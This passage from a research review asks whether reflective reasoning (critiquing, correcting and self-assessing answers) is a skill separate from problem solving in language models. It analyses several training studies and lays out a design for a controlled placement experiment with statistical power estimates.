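Training on critiques worked better than training on solutions for every model, but only by 0.8 to 2.6 points. The 7B model's score of 61.7 was the highest from seven mixtures of corrections and confirmations, which the researchers compared on the same four tests. The other six averaged 60.5, so a fairer estimate of the lead over solutions is about 1.4 points.

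Differences in problem difficulty could explain a lead of this size. In the best mixture, two thirds of the critiques correct answers the model first got wrong. The control may have contained easier problems, since the researchers describe matching only the amount of data. The gains are therefore weak evidence that learning to criticise answers helps a model solve problems.

The form of the critiques can determine whether training on them helps or hurts a model. When Wang, Song and colleagues trained the 7B model on the short critiques from *Critique Fine-Tuning*, its score on AIME 2024 fell from 55.6 to 44.8. Those critiques had helped models that answered briefly, but they probably taught this one to cut its reasoning short.

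### Good solvers can be poor correctors

Wang, Song and colleagues also measured correction directly, but only on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. An older mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, solved 7 of them. Versions of the 7B reasoning model then read the older model's attempts, criticised them and gave their own answers.

| Version of the reasoning model | Accuracy when solving alone | Accuracy after reading the attempts | Wrong attempts corrected | Right attempts spoiled |
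|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before critique training | 55.6% | 20.0% | 1 | 2 |
| Trained on own critiques | 60.2% | 33.3% | 4 | 1 |
| Trained on DeepSeek-R1's critiques | 60.2% | 40.0% | 6 | 1 |
| Own critiques, then reinforcement learning | 63.1% | 50.0% | 9 | 1 |

The model in the first row solves more than half of these problems by itself, but got only a fifth right after reading a weaker model's attempts. GPT-4-turbo lost accuracy in the same way in the error-correction test used for RefAug, though by much less.

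The reinforcement learning in the last row rewarded correct answers and also used a language model to score whether the reflections in each response were truthful, specific and useful for fixing mistakes. From the first row to the last, solving accuracy rose by 7.5 points and accuracy after reading the attempts rose by 30. The 30-point gain is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real, but the gain from critique training alone could be chance. The pattern supports separate skills, at least in the sense that a model can be good at solving and still need specific training to use someone else's flawed work.

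Learning to criticise doesn't guarantee that a model can improve its own answers either. Wang, Yue and Chen had their best critique-trained model check each of its solutions and try again, up to eight times, until it approved one. At a low sampling temperature, it scored 77.9 on MATH this way, compared with 78.8 when it answered without checking. One problem was to count the possible pairings from four bowls and four glasses in matching colours. The model approved its answer of 1 in one attempt and rejected its correct answer of 16 in another.

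Verdicts can be more useful for choosing among many attempts. Chen, Wang and colleagues took 32 answers per question from the 1.5B model trained to judge answers and combined a majority vote with the model's own verdicts. This raised its score from 55.2 to 56.4 on MATH-500 and from 25.8 to 27.2 on Olympiad Bench. When the model was trained to solve problems instead, adding verdicts lowered its MATH-500 score by 1.2 points and raised its Olympiad Bench score by only 0.2. These differences are small, but they match the finding that training this model to solve problems didn't change how well it judged answers.

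### An assessment the model never writes in use

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Completion Learning for Language Models*, trained models to assess their answers after giving them. Each training sequence contains reasoning, an answer, a marker, a written evaluation and a predicted reward. After training, the model stops generating at the marker, so training on the assessments can help only by changing the weights, as with RefAug.

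Every batch combines three kinds of training:

loss = −log P(a | q) − log P(e | q, a′) + reinforcement-learning loss

Here a is the reasoning and answer from the original dataset, a′ is an attempt by GPT-4.1, and e is GPT-4.1's assessment of that attempt. The model isn't trained to write a′, which can be wrong as long as it is assessed as wrong. This is an important difference from RefAug, where the reflective text almost always follows a correct solution.

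For the third part, the model writes eight complete sequences for each question and earns a reward that is the sum of three scores. One is for a correct answer and one is for including all the sections. The third, the consistency reward, measures how well the model predicted its other scores:

consistency = 1 − |predicted reward − actual reward|

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, where the researchers tested the separate parts of the method.

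| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | LLaMA3.2-3B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of solutions | 73.2 | 51.1 | 56.1 | 60.1 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning together | 76.7 | 56.8 | 61.1 | 64.9 |
| The same, plus an assessment with no reward for accuracy | 78.0 | 56.0 | 63.8 | 65.9 |
| Full method without the consistency reward | 77.4 | 56.3 | 64.6 | 66.1 |
| Full method without GPT-4.1's assessments | 78.2 | 56.9 | 66.0 | 67.0 |
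| Full method | 78.9 | 58.3 | 66.6 | 67.9 |

The second row is the right baseline, because it includes both kinds of training but no assessment. The full method scores 3.1 points higher, about three standard errors. A third of that lead comes from having the model write an assessment, even with no reward for getting it right. The consistency reward seems to add more than GPT-4.1's assessments do, but each of these gains is only one or two standard errors, so their order of importance is uncertain.

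On the other two datasets, the researchers compared the full method with imitation alone and with imitation followed by reinforcement learning, which was the stronger baseline. The full method beat that baseline by 4.6 points on StrategyQA, which has only about 230 test questions. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, it beat the baseline by 3.2 points with the 7B model, but the two scored almost the same with the other two models.

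Some of these gains may come from following the answer format better rather than solving more problems. Fei and colleagues accept an answer only if it appears exactly in the required place, and they acknowledge that this lowers their scores. Wang, Yue and Chen measured 85.4 on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-7B without further training, compared with 78.9 for Fei and colleagues' full method.

The evidence about self-assessment is weaker. Fei and colleagues report that the consistency reward fluctuated widely at the start of training, then stayed around 0.9. By the end, about 90% of the model's answers to the training questions were correct, so a model that always predicted full marks would also have scored about 0.9. The same reward would have been stronger evidence of accurate self-assessment early in training, when about 60% of the answers were correct. The researchers didn't test the assessments on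 new questions.

Fei and colleagues also prove that a sequence with an assessment carries more information than one without, provided the assessment isn't redundant. They offer this as proof that the method helps, but it doesn't establish that the extra information improves the answers. The experiments modestly support transfer from assessing to solving, and the study doesn't test transfer from solving to assessing.

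### Starting from a failed attempt

*ReflectRL* begins with the observation that reflecting on a flawed solution can be easier than solving a problem afresh. Bi and colleagues measure this as

reflection gain = P(correct | q, flawed attempt) − P(correct | q)

The training data includes 69,000 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 that an automatic checker had marked wrong. At first during reinforcement learning, the smaller model sees one of these wrong attempts in four of its eight tries at each question. The prompt presents it as a reference solution that may contain subtle mistakes. The number of tries that include a wrong attempt gradually falls to zero, so by the end the model is practising ordinary forward reasoning.

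This can help even if the model learns nothing about reflection. The algorithm, GRPO, scores each response relative to the others for the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If all eight responses to a question are wrong, the model has no difference between them to learn from. Adding a useful hint to some of the attempts can produce a few correct responses, and the model can then learn from the question.

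The main results are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Training | Six mathematics tests | Three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 20.9 |
| GRPO with flawed attempts | 42.4 | 40.0 |
| DAPO | 38.4 | 25.3 |
| DAPO with flawed attempts | 43.5 | 37.0 |

More than half of the 5.4-point gain over GRPO in mathematics comes from one test, Minerva, where the score rose from 19.1 to 37.5. The MATH-500 score stayed at 77.2. The large gain outside mathematics comes mostly from ARC-c, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where the score rose from 22.5 to 65.4. Random guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the model trained with plain GRPO probably often failed to give a usable answer. Better formatting could therefore explain much of the improvement, which Bi and colleagues interpret as general reasoning ability.

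The method added less to the smaller Qwen models, 1.3 points for the 1.5B version and 1.7 for the 3B. Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.9 with GRPO and 13.6 with the method, but GRPO had lowered that model's score, which was 7.1 without training.

How much reflection helps depends heavily on whose mistakes the model sees. Attempts by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, gave the largest gain, while the model's own failures helped only a little. Failures by a weaker model, shuffled attempts, and attempts reduced to their final answer all made the model less accurate than solving alone. Both the correct opening part of an attempt and the part with the error contributed to the gain.

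The results fit better with the flawed attempt acting as a partial hint from a stronger model than with the benefit coming mainly from practice at finding mistakes. If practice were the main benefit, the model's own failures should have been useful too. The results also explain why the reasoning model in Wang, Song and colleagues' correction test did so badly, since it was reading attempts by a model much worse at those problems.

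Correct attempts by DeepSeek-R1 helped as hints only at first, and then training collapsed. Bi and colleagues argue that a flawed attempt, unlike a correct one, forces the model to find and fix mistakes. Another possible reason is that the model can copy the answer from a correct attempt, and copying is useless once the attempt is removed.

The reflection gain from DeepSeek-R1's attempts, which is how much more accurate the model is with a flawed attempt than without one, also grew steadily during training. The model may have become better at correcting mistakes or only at using hints, and the final tests can't show which because they contain only standalone questions. The growth also isn't evidence of transfer from solving to repairing, since the model practised both tasks. *ReflectRL* supports at most one-way transfer, from repairing to solving.

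*Meta-Reflection* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, stores information from reflections on past attempts in trainable vectors outside the model's main weights. The model retrieves some of these vectors when it reads a new question. This raised LLaMA-3.1's accuracy on GSM8K to 85.3%, compared with 80.7% for a standard fine-tuning method. The vectors' training also used the corrected solutions, so the gain may not come from the reflections themselves.

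### Suppressing reflection inside the model

Training results can't show whether solving and reflecting use different internal mechanisms. A more direct test is to weaken reflection inside a trained model and check whether forward reasoning still works.

*From Emergence to Control* (2025) describes the usual method, which resembles the one Cheng and colleagues used for confidence. Researchers subtract the model's average internal state over ordinary passages from its average over reflective passages, then strengthen or weaken the state along the resulting direction.

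Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Steering*, argue that the subtraction also picks up signals for ordinary reasoning. They estimate a general reasoning direction from the average of all the passages and remove the part of the reflection direction that overlaps with it. They call this a rough approximation and don't claim to have fully separated the two. With h for the model's state and d for the cleaned direction, scaled to length one, the intervention is

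h′ = h − (1 − α)(d · h)d

Setting α = 1 changes nothing, and setting α = 0 removes the component along d. The researchers apply this intervention only at layers where it steadily reduced reflection in trial runs. The results are for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| α | MATH-500: tokens | MATH-500: accuracy | GPQA: tokens | GPQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 4,679 | 95.1 | 7,091 | 71.9 |
| 0.7 | 3,657 | 94.9 | 5,605 | 70.4 |
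| 0.3 | 3,292 | 94.6 | 5,437 | 69.7 |
| 0 | 3,439 | 93.5 | 5,368 | 68.9 |

Mild suppression shortened the reasoning by more than a fifth and left accuracy in mathematics almost intact. Stronger suppression lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 3.0 on GPQA. Even the mild setting may reduce accuracy slightly, since accuracy fell by 0.1 to 2.1 points in all six combinations of three models and two tests. On 500 new mathematics problems it fell by 0.6 points, and the researchers couldn't rule out a loss of more than one point.

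A small loss of accuracy would be expected if forward reasoning were undamaged and the model merely reflected less, since stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer also lowered accuracy by a few points. But final accuracy depends on both forward reasoning and reflection, and Hu and colleagues didn't measure whether first answers stayed as good or whether the model became worse at correcting mistakes. Removing the direction completely shortened the traces by only about a quarter, so much of the reflection probably remained.

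Cleaning the direction seemed to help preserve accuracy. On GPQA, suppression along the uncleaned direction lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.2%, while suppression along the cleaned one left it at 70.7%. That difference is seven questions out of 198, less than one standard error. Suppression along the uncleaned direction also removed twice as many tokens, so weaker suppression might have preserved accuracy too.

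*Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) found a clearer drop in accuracy when reflection was suppressed, and a smaller gain when it was strengthened. However, suppression encouraged the model to stop reasoning early, which could also have cut off forward reasoning. Strengthening the reflection direction also helped less than instructing the model to reflect.

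These results, like the confidence signal that Cheng and colleagues found, support the idea that a partly separate mechanism controls how much a model reflects, but not that the reflection itself uses a separate mechanism. Stronger evidence for that would come from an intervention that leaves first answers unchanged but makes the model worse at correcting a wrong solution it has been given.

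## What a decisive front-versus-back test would need

The experiments described so far differ in several ways at once, so their results don't combine into one test of whether reflective reasoning is a separate skill. The table compares the main designs. Its fifth column shows where the model writes the added text when it answers test questions.

| Experiment | Solution in the text | Added text | Position | Written in the test | Reflective tasks |
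|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Worked | Alternative method and extension | Front and back | Front only | Yes |
| *MetaLadder*, placement rerun | Worked | The same, or an analogous problem | Front and back | Front only | No |
| *MetaLadder*, shortcut | Worked | Analogous problem | Front | Neither | No |
| Fei and colleagues | Worked | Assessment and predicted reward | Back | Neither | No |
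| Kang and colleagues, cut traces | Worked, up to a first candidate answer | Further checks | Back | Back | Own mistakes only |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Bare answer | Explanation, whole, shuffled or cut | Front and back | Front only | No |
| *Post-Reasoning*, prompts and training | Bare answer | Justification | Back | Back | No |

Only Zhang and colleagues compared front and back placement on reflective tasks, and they used one base model, Mistral, and left out MINT, the test with feedback over several turns. The experiments with bare answers never gave a model earlier work to continue or correct, and none of those with worked solutions scrambled the added text. *MetaLadder* skipped front-placed text at test time, but only for its own analogies and only on single questions. Skipping RefAug's text on the reflective tasks would take little compute and would show whether the front model lacks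 a skill or does worse because of the text it writes.

### The interaction in RefAug's figures

The claim that placement matters more for reflective tasks than for single questions concerns an interaction, which is a difference between two differences. For error correction, Zhang and colleagues' scores give

(80.20 − 68.29) − (56.80 − 55.34) = 11.91 − 1.46 = 10.45 points

Measuring in percentage points can by itself create an interaction, because a point is harder to gain near 0% or 100% than in the middle. A common remedy is to convert each proportion p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches both ends of the scale. In log-odds, back placement leads by 0.63 on error correction, 0.06 on single questions, and 0.60 and 0.78 on the second and third turns of the follow-up task. The interaction remains, so it is not an artefact of the percentage scale.

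GSM8K makes a cleaner comparison than the average of seven tests because the error-correction task uses the same 1,319 questions. Back placement led by only 0.15 points on GSM8K, so the interaction grows to 11.76 points, or nearly five standard errors assuming the four scores are independent.

But one underlying ability can still produce a large interaction if the two tests differ in sensitivity, and log-odds is only one possible scale.

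### The missing half of the double dissociation

Compared with no reflective text, front placement raised single-question accuracy by 7.5 points and raised none of the reflective scores. A double dissociation would also require a change that raises reflective scores without changing single-question accuracy. Back placement raised both, and no model in the ablation shows the required pattern.

Moving the text from front to back raised mainly the reflective scores, but it doesn't supply the missing half because that change starts from the front model, not from the one without reflective text. All three models could still lie on a single scale of competence if reflective scores stay flat in the lower part of the scale and rise only higher up.

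This explanation fails if front placement really lowered the reflective scores, because competence can't rise and fall at once. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, call such a pattern a reversed association. As scores on one task rise, scores on the other rise between some conditions and fall between others. They proposed it as a replacement for single and double dissociations, because a single process can produce both of those. RefAug's scores show this pattern. With no reflective text, front placement and back placement, single-question accuracy is 47.88, 55.34 and 56.80, while error correction is 72.08, 68.29 and 80.20. However, the fall of 3.8 points is only about two standard errors. Measuring it precisely would be as useful as finding the missing half.

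A fall in score is better evidence than a flat score. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with a barometer whose needle sometimes sticks. A still needle doesn't show that the pressure is constant, because it may be stuck, but a falling needle does show that the pressure is falling, provided that the barometer has no tendency to move the wrong way.

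Liang and colleagues' general instructions come close to providing the missing half of a double dissociation for follow-up questions, since they improved second-turn accuracy and hardly changed first-turn accuracy. But the instructions contain no reflection on mathematics. A double dissociation that relied on them would show that follow-up questions need an additional skill, which could be as ordinary as reading a request carefully.

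It may also be impossible to improve correction without improving solving. A model that repairs a wrong solution usually has to work out the right one, and training on critiques improved both abilities. Checking could therefore be a real, separately trainable skill even if the clean reverse pattern never appeared, so the test should also measure whether reflective scores rise more than the improvement in solving predicts.

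### The models to train

Each version below starts from the same base model and uses the same questions and worked solutions.

| Version | What it would rule out |
|---|---|
| No added text | Mistaking harm from front placement for a benefit of back placement |
| Front placement | (needed for the basic comparison) |
| Back placement | (needed for the basic comparison) |
| Front placement, rewritten to make sense before a solution | Awkward or misleading wording in the front text |
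| Back placement, shuffled | A benefit from relevant vocabulary alone |
| The same reflection as a separate second turn | An effect of where the response begins and ends |
| Unrelated conversation of equal length after the solution | General practice at continuing after an answer, or at longer texts |
| Front placement, with the text skipped or deleted in the test | Clutter, and mistakes copied from the front text |

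The last version needs no separate training because it tests the front models under two conditions. In one, researchers would force the model to begin its solution immediately. In the other, the model would write the front text as usual, and researchers would delete that text before the next question. A model that has always written a reflection first may behave oddly when forced to skip it. Leaving the front text out of a small share of training examples would make skipping familiar, but it would also give the model some practice at solving from the question alone.

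The front text should set out an approach and a general case without referring to an earlier solution, which takes more than deleting the words "another method". It should also stop before the final result so that the model can't copy it. Researchers should remove sections that contain mistakes, because a faulty section before a correct solution may teach the model to ignore what it has just written. Zhang and colleagues checked 25 of GPT-4-turbo's sections for MATH problems by hand and found 76% of the alternative methods and 72% of the follow-ups free of errors.

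For mathematical text, the test needs two levels of shuffling. Shuffling the sentences keeps each calculation intact but loses the argument, and shuffling the words keeps only the vocabulary. If a model trained on shuffled words matched the back model on single questions but not on reflective tasks, vocabulary could explain the general gain but not the back model's advantage on reflective tasks.

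Training on reflection as a separate second turn would test whether a mismatch between RefAug's training and its tests matters. In a back-placed training example, the model's response contains both the solution and the reflection. In the follow-up and error-correction tests, Zhang and colleagues put the whole earlier conversation into the instruction, so the order matches training but the response starts at a different point. If this difference matters, a model trained on reflection as a second turn should do better on those tests than the back model, even though both learned from the same words.

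In the unrelated conversation, a user might ask for a recipe or a translation after each mathematics solution. This resembles Liang and colleagues' general instructions, except that the conversation always follows a solution and is as long as the reflective text. Matching the length matters because RefAug made the average training example about five times as long. If training averages the loss over all tokens, the added text greatly reduces the solution's weight in each update.

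The test would require modest resources. Zhang and colleagues trained on 15,000 RefAug examples in 90 minutes on eight A100 processors. Training seven versions with five runs each would take about 53 hours on the same machine, and writing and checking the new text would take additional work.

### Reflective tests in an unfamiliar format

If the back model has learned to reflect, it should be able to reflect on earlier work that doesn't look like its training examples. Suppose the question about twelve pens at three for £2 comes with a pupil's answer sheet. Line 1 reads 12 ÷ 3 = 4, line 2 reads 4 × 2 = 9, and line 3 gives the answer as £9. The model has to name the first wrong line, or say there isn't one, and then give the right total. There is no conversation, and no user says the answer is wrong.

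Asking for the line that contains the error prevents a model from passing by ignoring the solution sheet and solving the problem from scratch. About half of the sheets should be correct, so that a model gains nothing by always claiming there is an error. Researchers would then report how many wrong solutions the model corrects and how many correct ones it makes wrong. People and several unrelated language models should write the sheets, because GPT-4 models wrote both the reflective text and the wrong solutions in the RefAug experiment.

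The test should also give every version the same correct first solution, whereas the existing follow-up task makes each model continue from its own answers. The follow-up question should depend on a number that appears only in that solution, because some of the existing follow-up questions can be answered without the earlier turns.

The familiar tests should stay in the experiment. A lead that appears only there is the main sign of a format effect.

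Each model would also answer the same questions without the answer sheets. Subtracting these scores from the scores with the sheets shows whether a supplied solution helps or distracts the model. Bi and colleagues define reflection gain as this difference.

### How many questions and training runs

Second- and third-turn accuracy in the RefAug ablation ran from 21% to 45%, so 30% is a reasonable planning figure. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ = 3 points at the usual 5% significance level. If each model answers a different set of questions, the number of questions per model is

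n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/δ² = 7.84 × 0.42/0.0009 ≈ 3,700

The existing tests have 1,319 questions, enough to detect about 5 points. MINT's mathematics section has 273, enough for about 11.

Giving both models the same questions reduces the number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference in score on each question, because the difficulty that both models share then cancels out:

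SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 1,800 questions are enough. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, can use simulation to do the same kind of calculation for correlated items.

An interaction is harder to detect than a difference between two scores because it includes the noise of four. Detecting a 3-point interaction would take about twice as many questions as detecting a 3-point difference, or 7,300 per test without pairing. An interaction as large as RefAug's 10 points needs only about 660, so the original experiment was big enough for its main finding, but it was too small to establish the modest fall under front placement.

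It was also too small to show that two versions are equal, which several of the predictions below require. A non-significant difference doesn't establish equality. Researchers have to choose a margin in advance, such as 3 points either way, and show that the difference lies inside it. At 30% accuracy this takes about 4,000 questions per model without pairing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such margins, together with a null test that compares two samples from the same model. The placement experiment could run a similar null test on two groups of back models that differ only in their random seeds. It should also include a positive control, such as a model trained directly on marked answer sheets, to check that the test can detect an improvement.

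In one of Miller's examples, 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference if each score is an exact probability with no randomness from sampling, which is possible when the answer is a single token. With worked solutions, researchers can instead reduce the randomness by sampling several answers to each question. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Two follow-up questions from the same conversation aren't independent, so the analysis has to treat each conversation as a unit. On one reading test with many questions per passage, grouping the questions by passage in this way tripled the standard error.

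Adding more test questions can't reduce the variation between training runs. Pei and colleagues' three identical runs had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on GSM8K. With one run per version, this variation alone gives the difference between two versions a standard error of 1.7 points. Five runs per version would reduce that to about 0.8. Zhang and colleagues trained models on three batches of annotations but tested them only on single questions, so their results can't replace these repeated runs.

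Relying on a single run is especially risky when testing for dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a neural network that had one mechanism but still produced apparent double dissociations, and attributes them to the extremes of ordinary variation in its performance. Someone who trained enough models and picked out the striking ones would find dissociations by chance.

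Multiple comparisons pose a similar danger, since seven trained versions make 21 pairs on every test. *evalci* applies Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows, to all pairs and not just the reported ones. Fixing a short list of comparisons before training would preserve more sensitivity. Weatherhead and colleagues numbered their hypotheses in this way. They had only eight models to compare and used a form of resampling designed for few groups, which would suit an experiment with five runs per version.

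### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Finished models differ in how well they solve problems as well as in what they trained on. State-trace analysis, a method psychologists use, allows for this. In the placement experiment, researchers would save each model at several points during training, run all the tests on every saved copy, and plot reflective accuracy against single-question accuracy, with one curve for each version.

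If one ability determines both scores, and more of it never lowers either, all the points should lie on a single rising curve. The shape of the curve doesn't matter, so the method doesn't require choosing between percentages and log-odds. If the back model's curve runs above the front model's, then models that solve the same number of problems differ in reflective accuracy, and one ability can't explain both scores.

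This works only if the curves overlap. RefAug's front and back models finished within 1.5 points of each other on single questions, but the model without reflective text finished more than 7 points below them. Researchers could compare that model with earlier checkpoints of the other two, which would require more testing but no more training.

Even two clearly separate curves would not establish two mechanisms. Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-Trace Analysis*, tried the method on small neural networks whose workings they knew completely. The networks learned to predict sequences of two symbols, X and Y. In some sequences, the third symbol of each group of three matched the first, and in others it was the other symbol. The researchers trained 128 networks at a low learning rate and 128 at a high one, with everything else the same. The high rate helped more with the matching sequences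 than with the non-matching ones. As a result, the two groups fell on two curves, even though every network had the same design and learned in the same way.

*MetaLadder* used half of RefAug's peak learning rate and a third of its training passes, so a plot combining the two studies could show two separate curves because of these differences alone. A new experiment needs to train all versions with the same settings.

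*Is state-trace analysis an appropriate tool* objects more broadly that the method was developed to identify when variation in a single parameter can explain the data, not to count cognitive systems. For language models, separate curves would therefore be evidence that training can change reflective accuracy independently of solving accuracy, but not that reflecting and solving use different internal components.

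### Correlations across existing models

Researchers could also look for separate abilities without training anything, by comparing many existing models' scores on solving and correcting. If the two abilities are separate, some models should be better at one than their score on the other predicts.

Analyses of this type often find that one general factor dominates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten standard benchmarks. But developers tend to improve many abilities at once, with more data, larger networks and better training, so two abilities can rise together across models even if developers could train either one alone.

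Adjusting for size removes only part of this problem. *CogBattery* (2026) gave psychological tasks to 54 models and found that the main dimension of variation had a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of parameter count. Removing the effect of size cut that dimension's share of the variation from 39% to 27%, and two dimensions remained. Using only the 12 key scores gave one dimension instead of two, so the number of abilities found depends partly on which scores are analyzed.

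A study of reflection could reduce this freedom by deciding beforehand which tests belong to which ability. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) does this for a well-known knowledge benchmark. It argues that factors extracted from the scores and interpreted afterwards are a product of the analysis, and the data can't reject them. A fixed statistical model with one factor for solving and one for correcting would be more informative because the data could reject it. But it would still only describe how the abilities vary among the language models that companies happen to have built. The placement experiment is meant to measure the effect of a change in training, which requires new training runs.

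### Predictions to fix in advance

The table shows what three explanations predict for models with equal single-question accuracy. The "best front version" is whichever scores highest among ordinary front placement, the rewritten text, and the two test conditions that skip or delete the text. Researchers should choose it using half of the questions and compare it with back placement on the other half, so that a lucky score doesn't bias the comparison.

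| Comparison | Separate skills | One shared skill | Format effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back against best front version, familiar tests | Back ahead | Equal | Back ahead |
| Back against best front version, unfamiliar tests | Back ahead | Equal | Equal |
| Unrelated conversation against no added text, familiar tests | Equal | Equal | Conversation ahead |
| Back against shuffled back, unfamiliar tests | Back ahead | Equal | Equal |

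"Equal" could mean a difference inside the 3-point margin, and "ahead" could mean a lead of at least 5 points whose confidence interval excludes 3. These thresholds are judgement calls, but they should be public before anyone sees the scores.

The second row matters most. Existing evidence doesn't strongly favour either outcome, because every reflective test of the front and back models has used a familiar layout. If back placement's 12-point lead in error correction shrank to 5 points on the answer sheets, we would naturally conclude that layout explains more than half of the effect and something closer to reflection explains the rest.

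A decisive test would need separate conclusions for follow-up questions and error correction, because training on general instructions improved only the follow-up scores. If back placement kept its lead on error correction but lost it on follow-up questions, that would be evidence for a skill at checking and against a general skill of reflection. The opposite result would suggest an ability to build on earlier work, which is closer to what RefAug's sections train.

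If the rewritten front text still raised single-question accuracy and still lowered reflective scores by 3 or 4 points, this time with enough questions and runs to rule out chance, that would establish the reversed association. A single scale of competence could not explain it, whatever happened in the other versions.

### Models that already reflect

The design above assumes a model that writes one solution and stops. Reasoning models check and revise their work in the text they write before the final answer, so "front" and "back" no longer have an obvious meaning for them.

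One option is to treat the first candidate answer as the end of the solution, using Kang and colleagues' method to find it. Front-placed text would go at the start of the reasoning, and back-placed text directly after the first candidate. Early stopping wouldn't work as it did for RefAug, because the back-placed text would come before the final answer and could change it. The test should therefore measure forward reasoning by the accuracy of the first candidate, which later text can't affect.

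The change from first to final answer depends on how many first answers are wrong, so a fairer measure of reflection would give every model the same mistake. Researchers could insert a trace that ends in a wrong candidate answer into each model's reasoning and let the model continue. They should do the same with traces that end in a correct candidate, to see how often the model abandons it. Presenting the same traces in the user's message would show whether a model treats another's work differently from what looks like its own.

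The test would also need harder problems. Qwen3.5-27B solves 97% of GSM8K with its reasoning switched on, which leaves almost no room for a difference between versions. But Kang and colleagues found that the first candidate answer appears later in the trace on AIME problems than on the easier MATH-500, so a fixed length limit would cut off more of the reflection on AIME. All versions need the same limit, with enough room after the first candidate, and researchers should report how often each version reaches the limit.

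Text after the visible answer avoids some of these difficulties. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) trains a model to think before its answer and judge the answer afterwards, and learning to judge improved its solving. After the first stage of training, which used only a teacher's verdicts, the model's choices among eight of its own answers were 1 to 2 points less accurate than random picks on two of the tests, AMC23 and GPQA-Diamond. Weighting the answers by its verdicts helped on every test only after reinforcement learning. But a placement experiment would need text that works both before and after the answer, such as RefAug's alternative methods. It couldn't use these verdicts, because a verdict makes no sense before there is an answer to judge.

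A model already trained on many reflective traces may gain little from 15,000 more examples in either position, in which case a null result wouldn't show whether the skills are separate. Starting from a base model that hasn't had reasoning training would help, provided its original training data didn't already contain many such traces. If the positive control, direct training on corrections, doesn't improve the model's correction score either, the experiment can't distinguish between the explanations.
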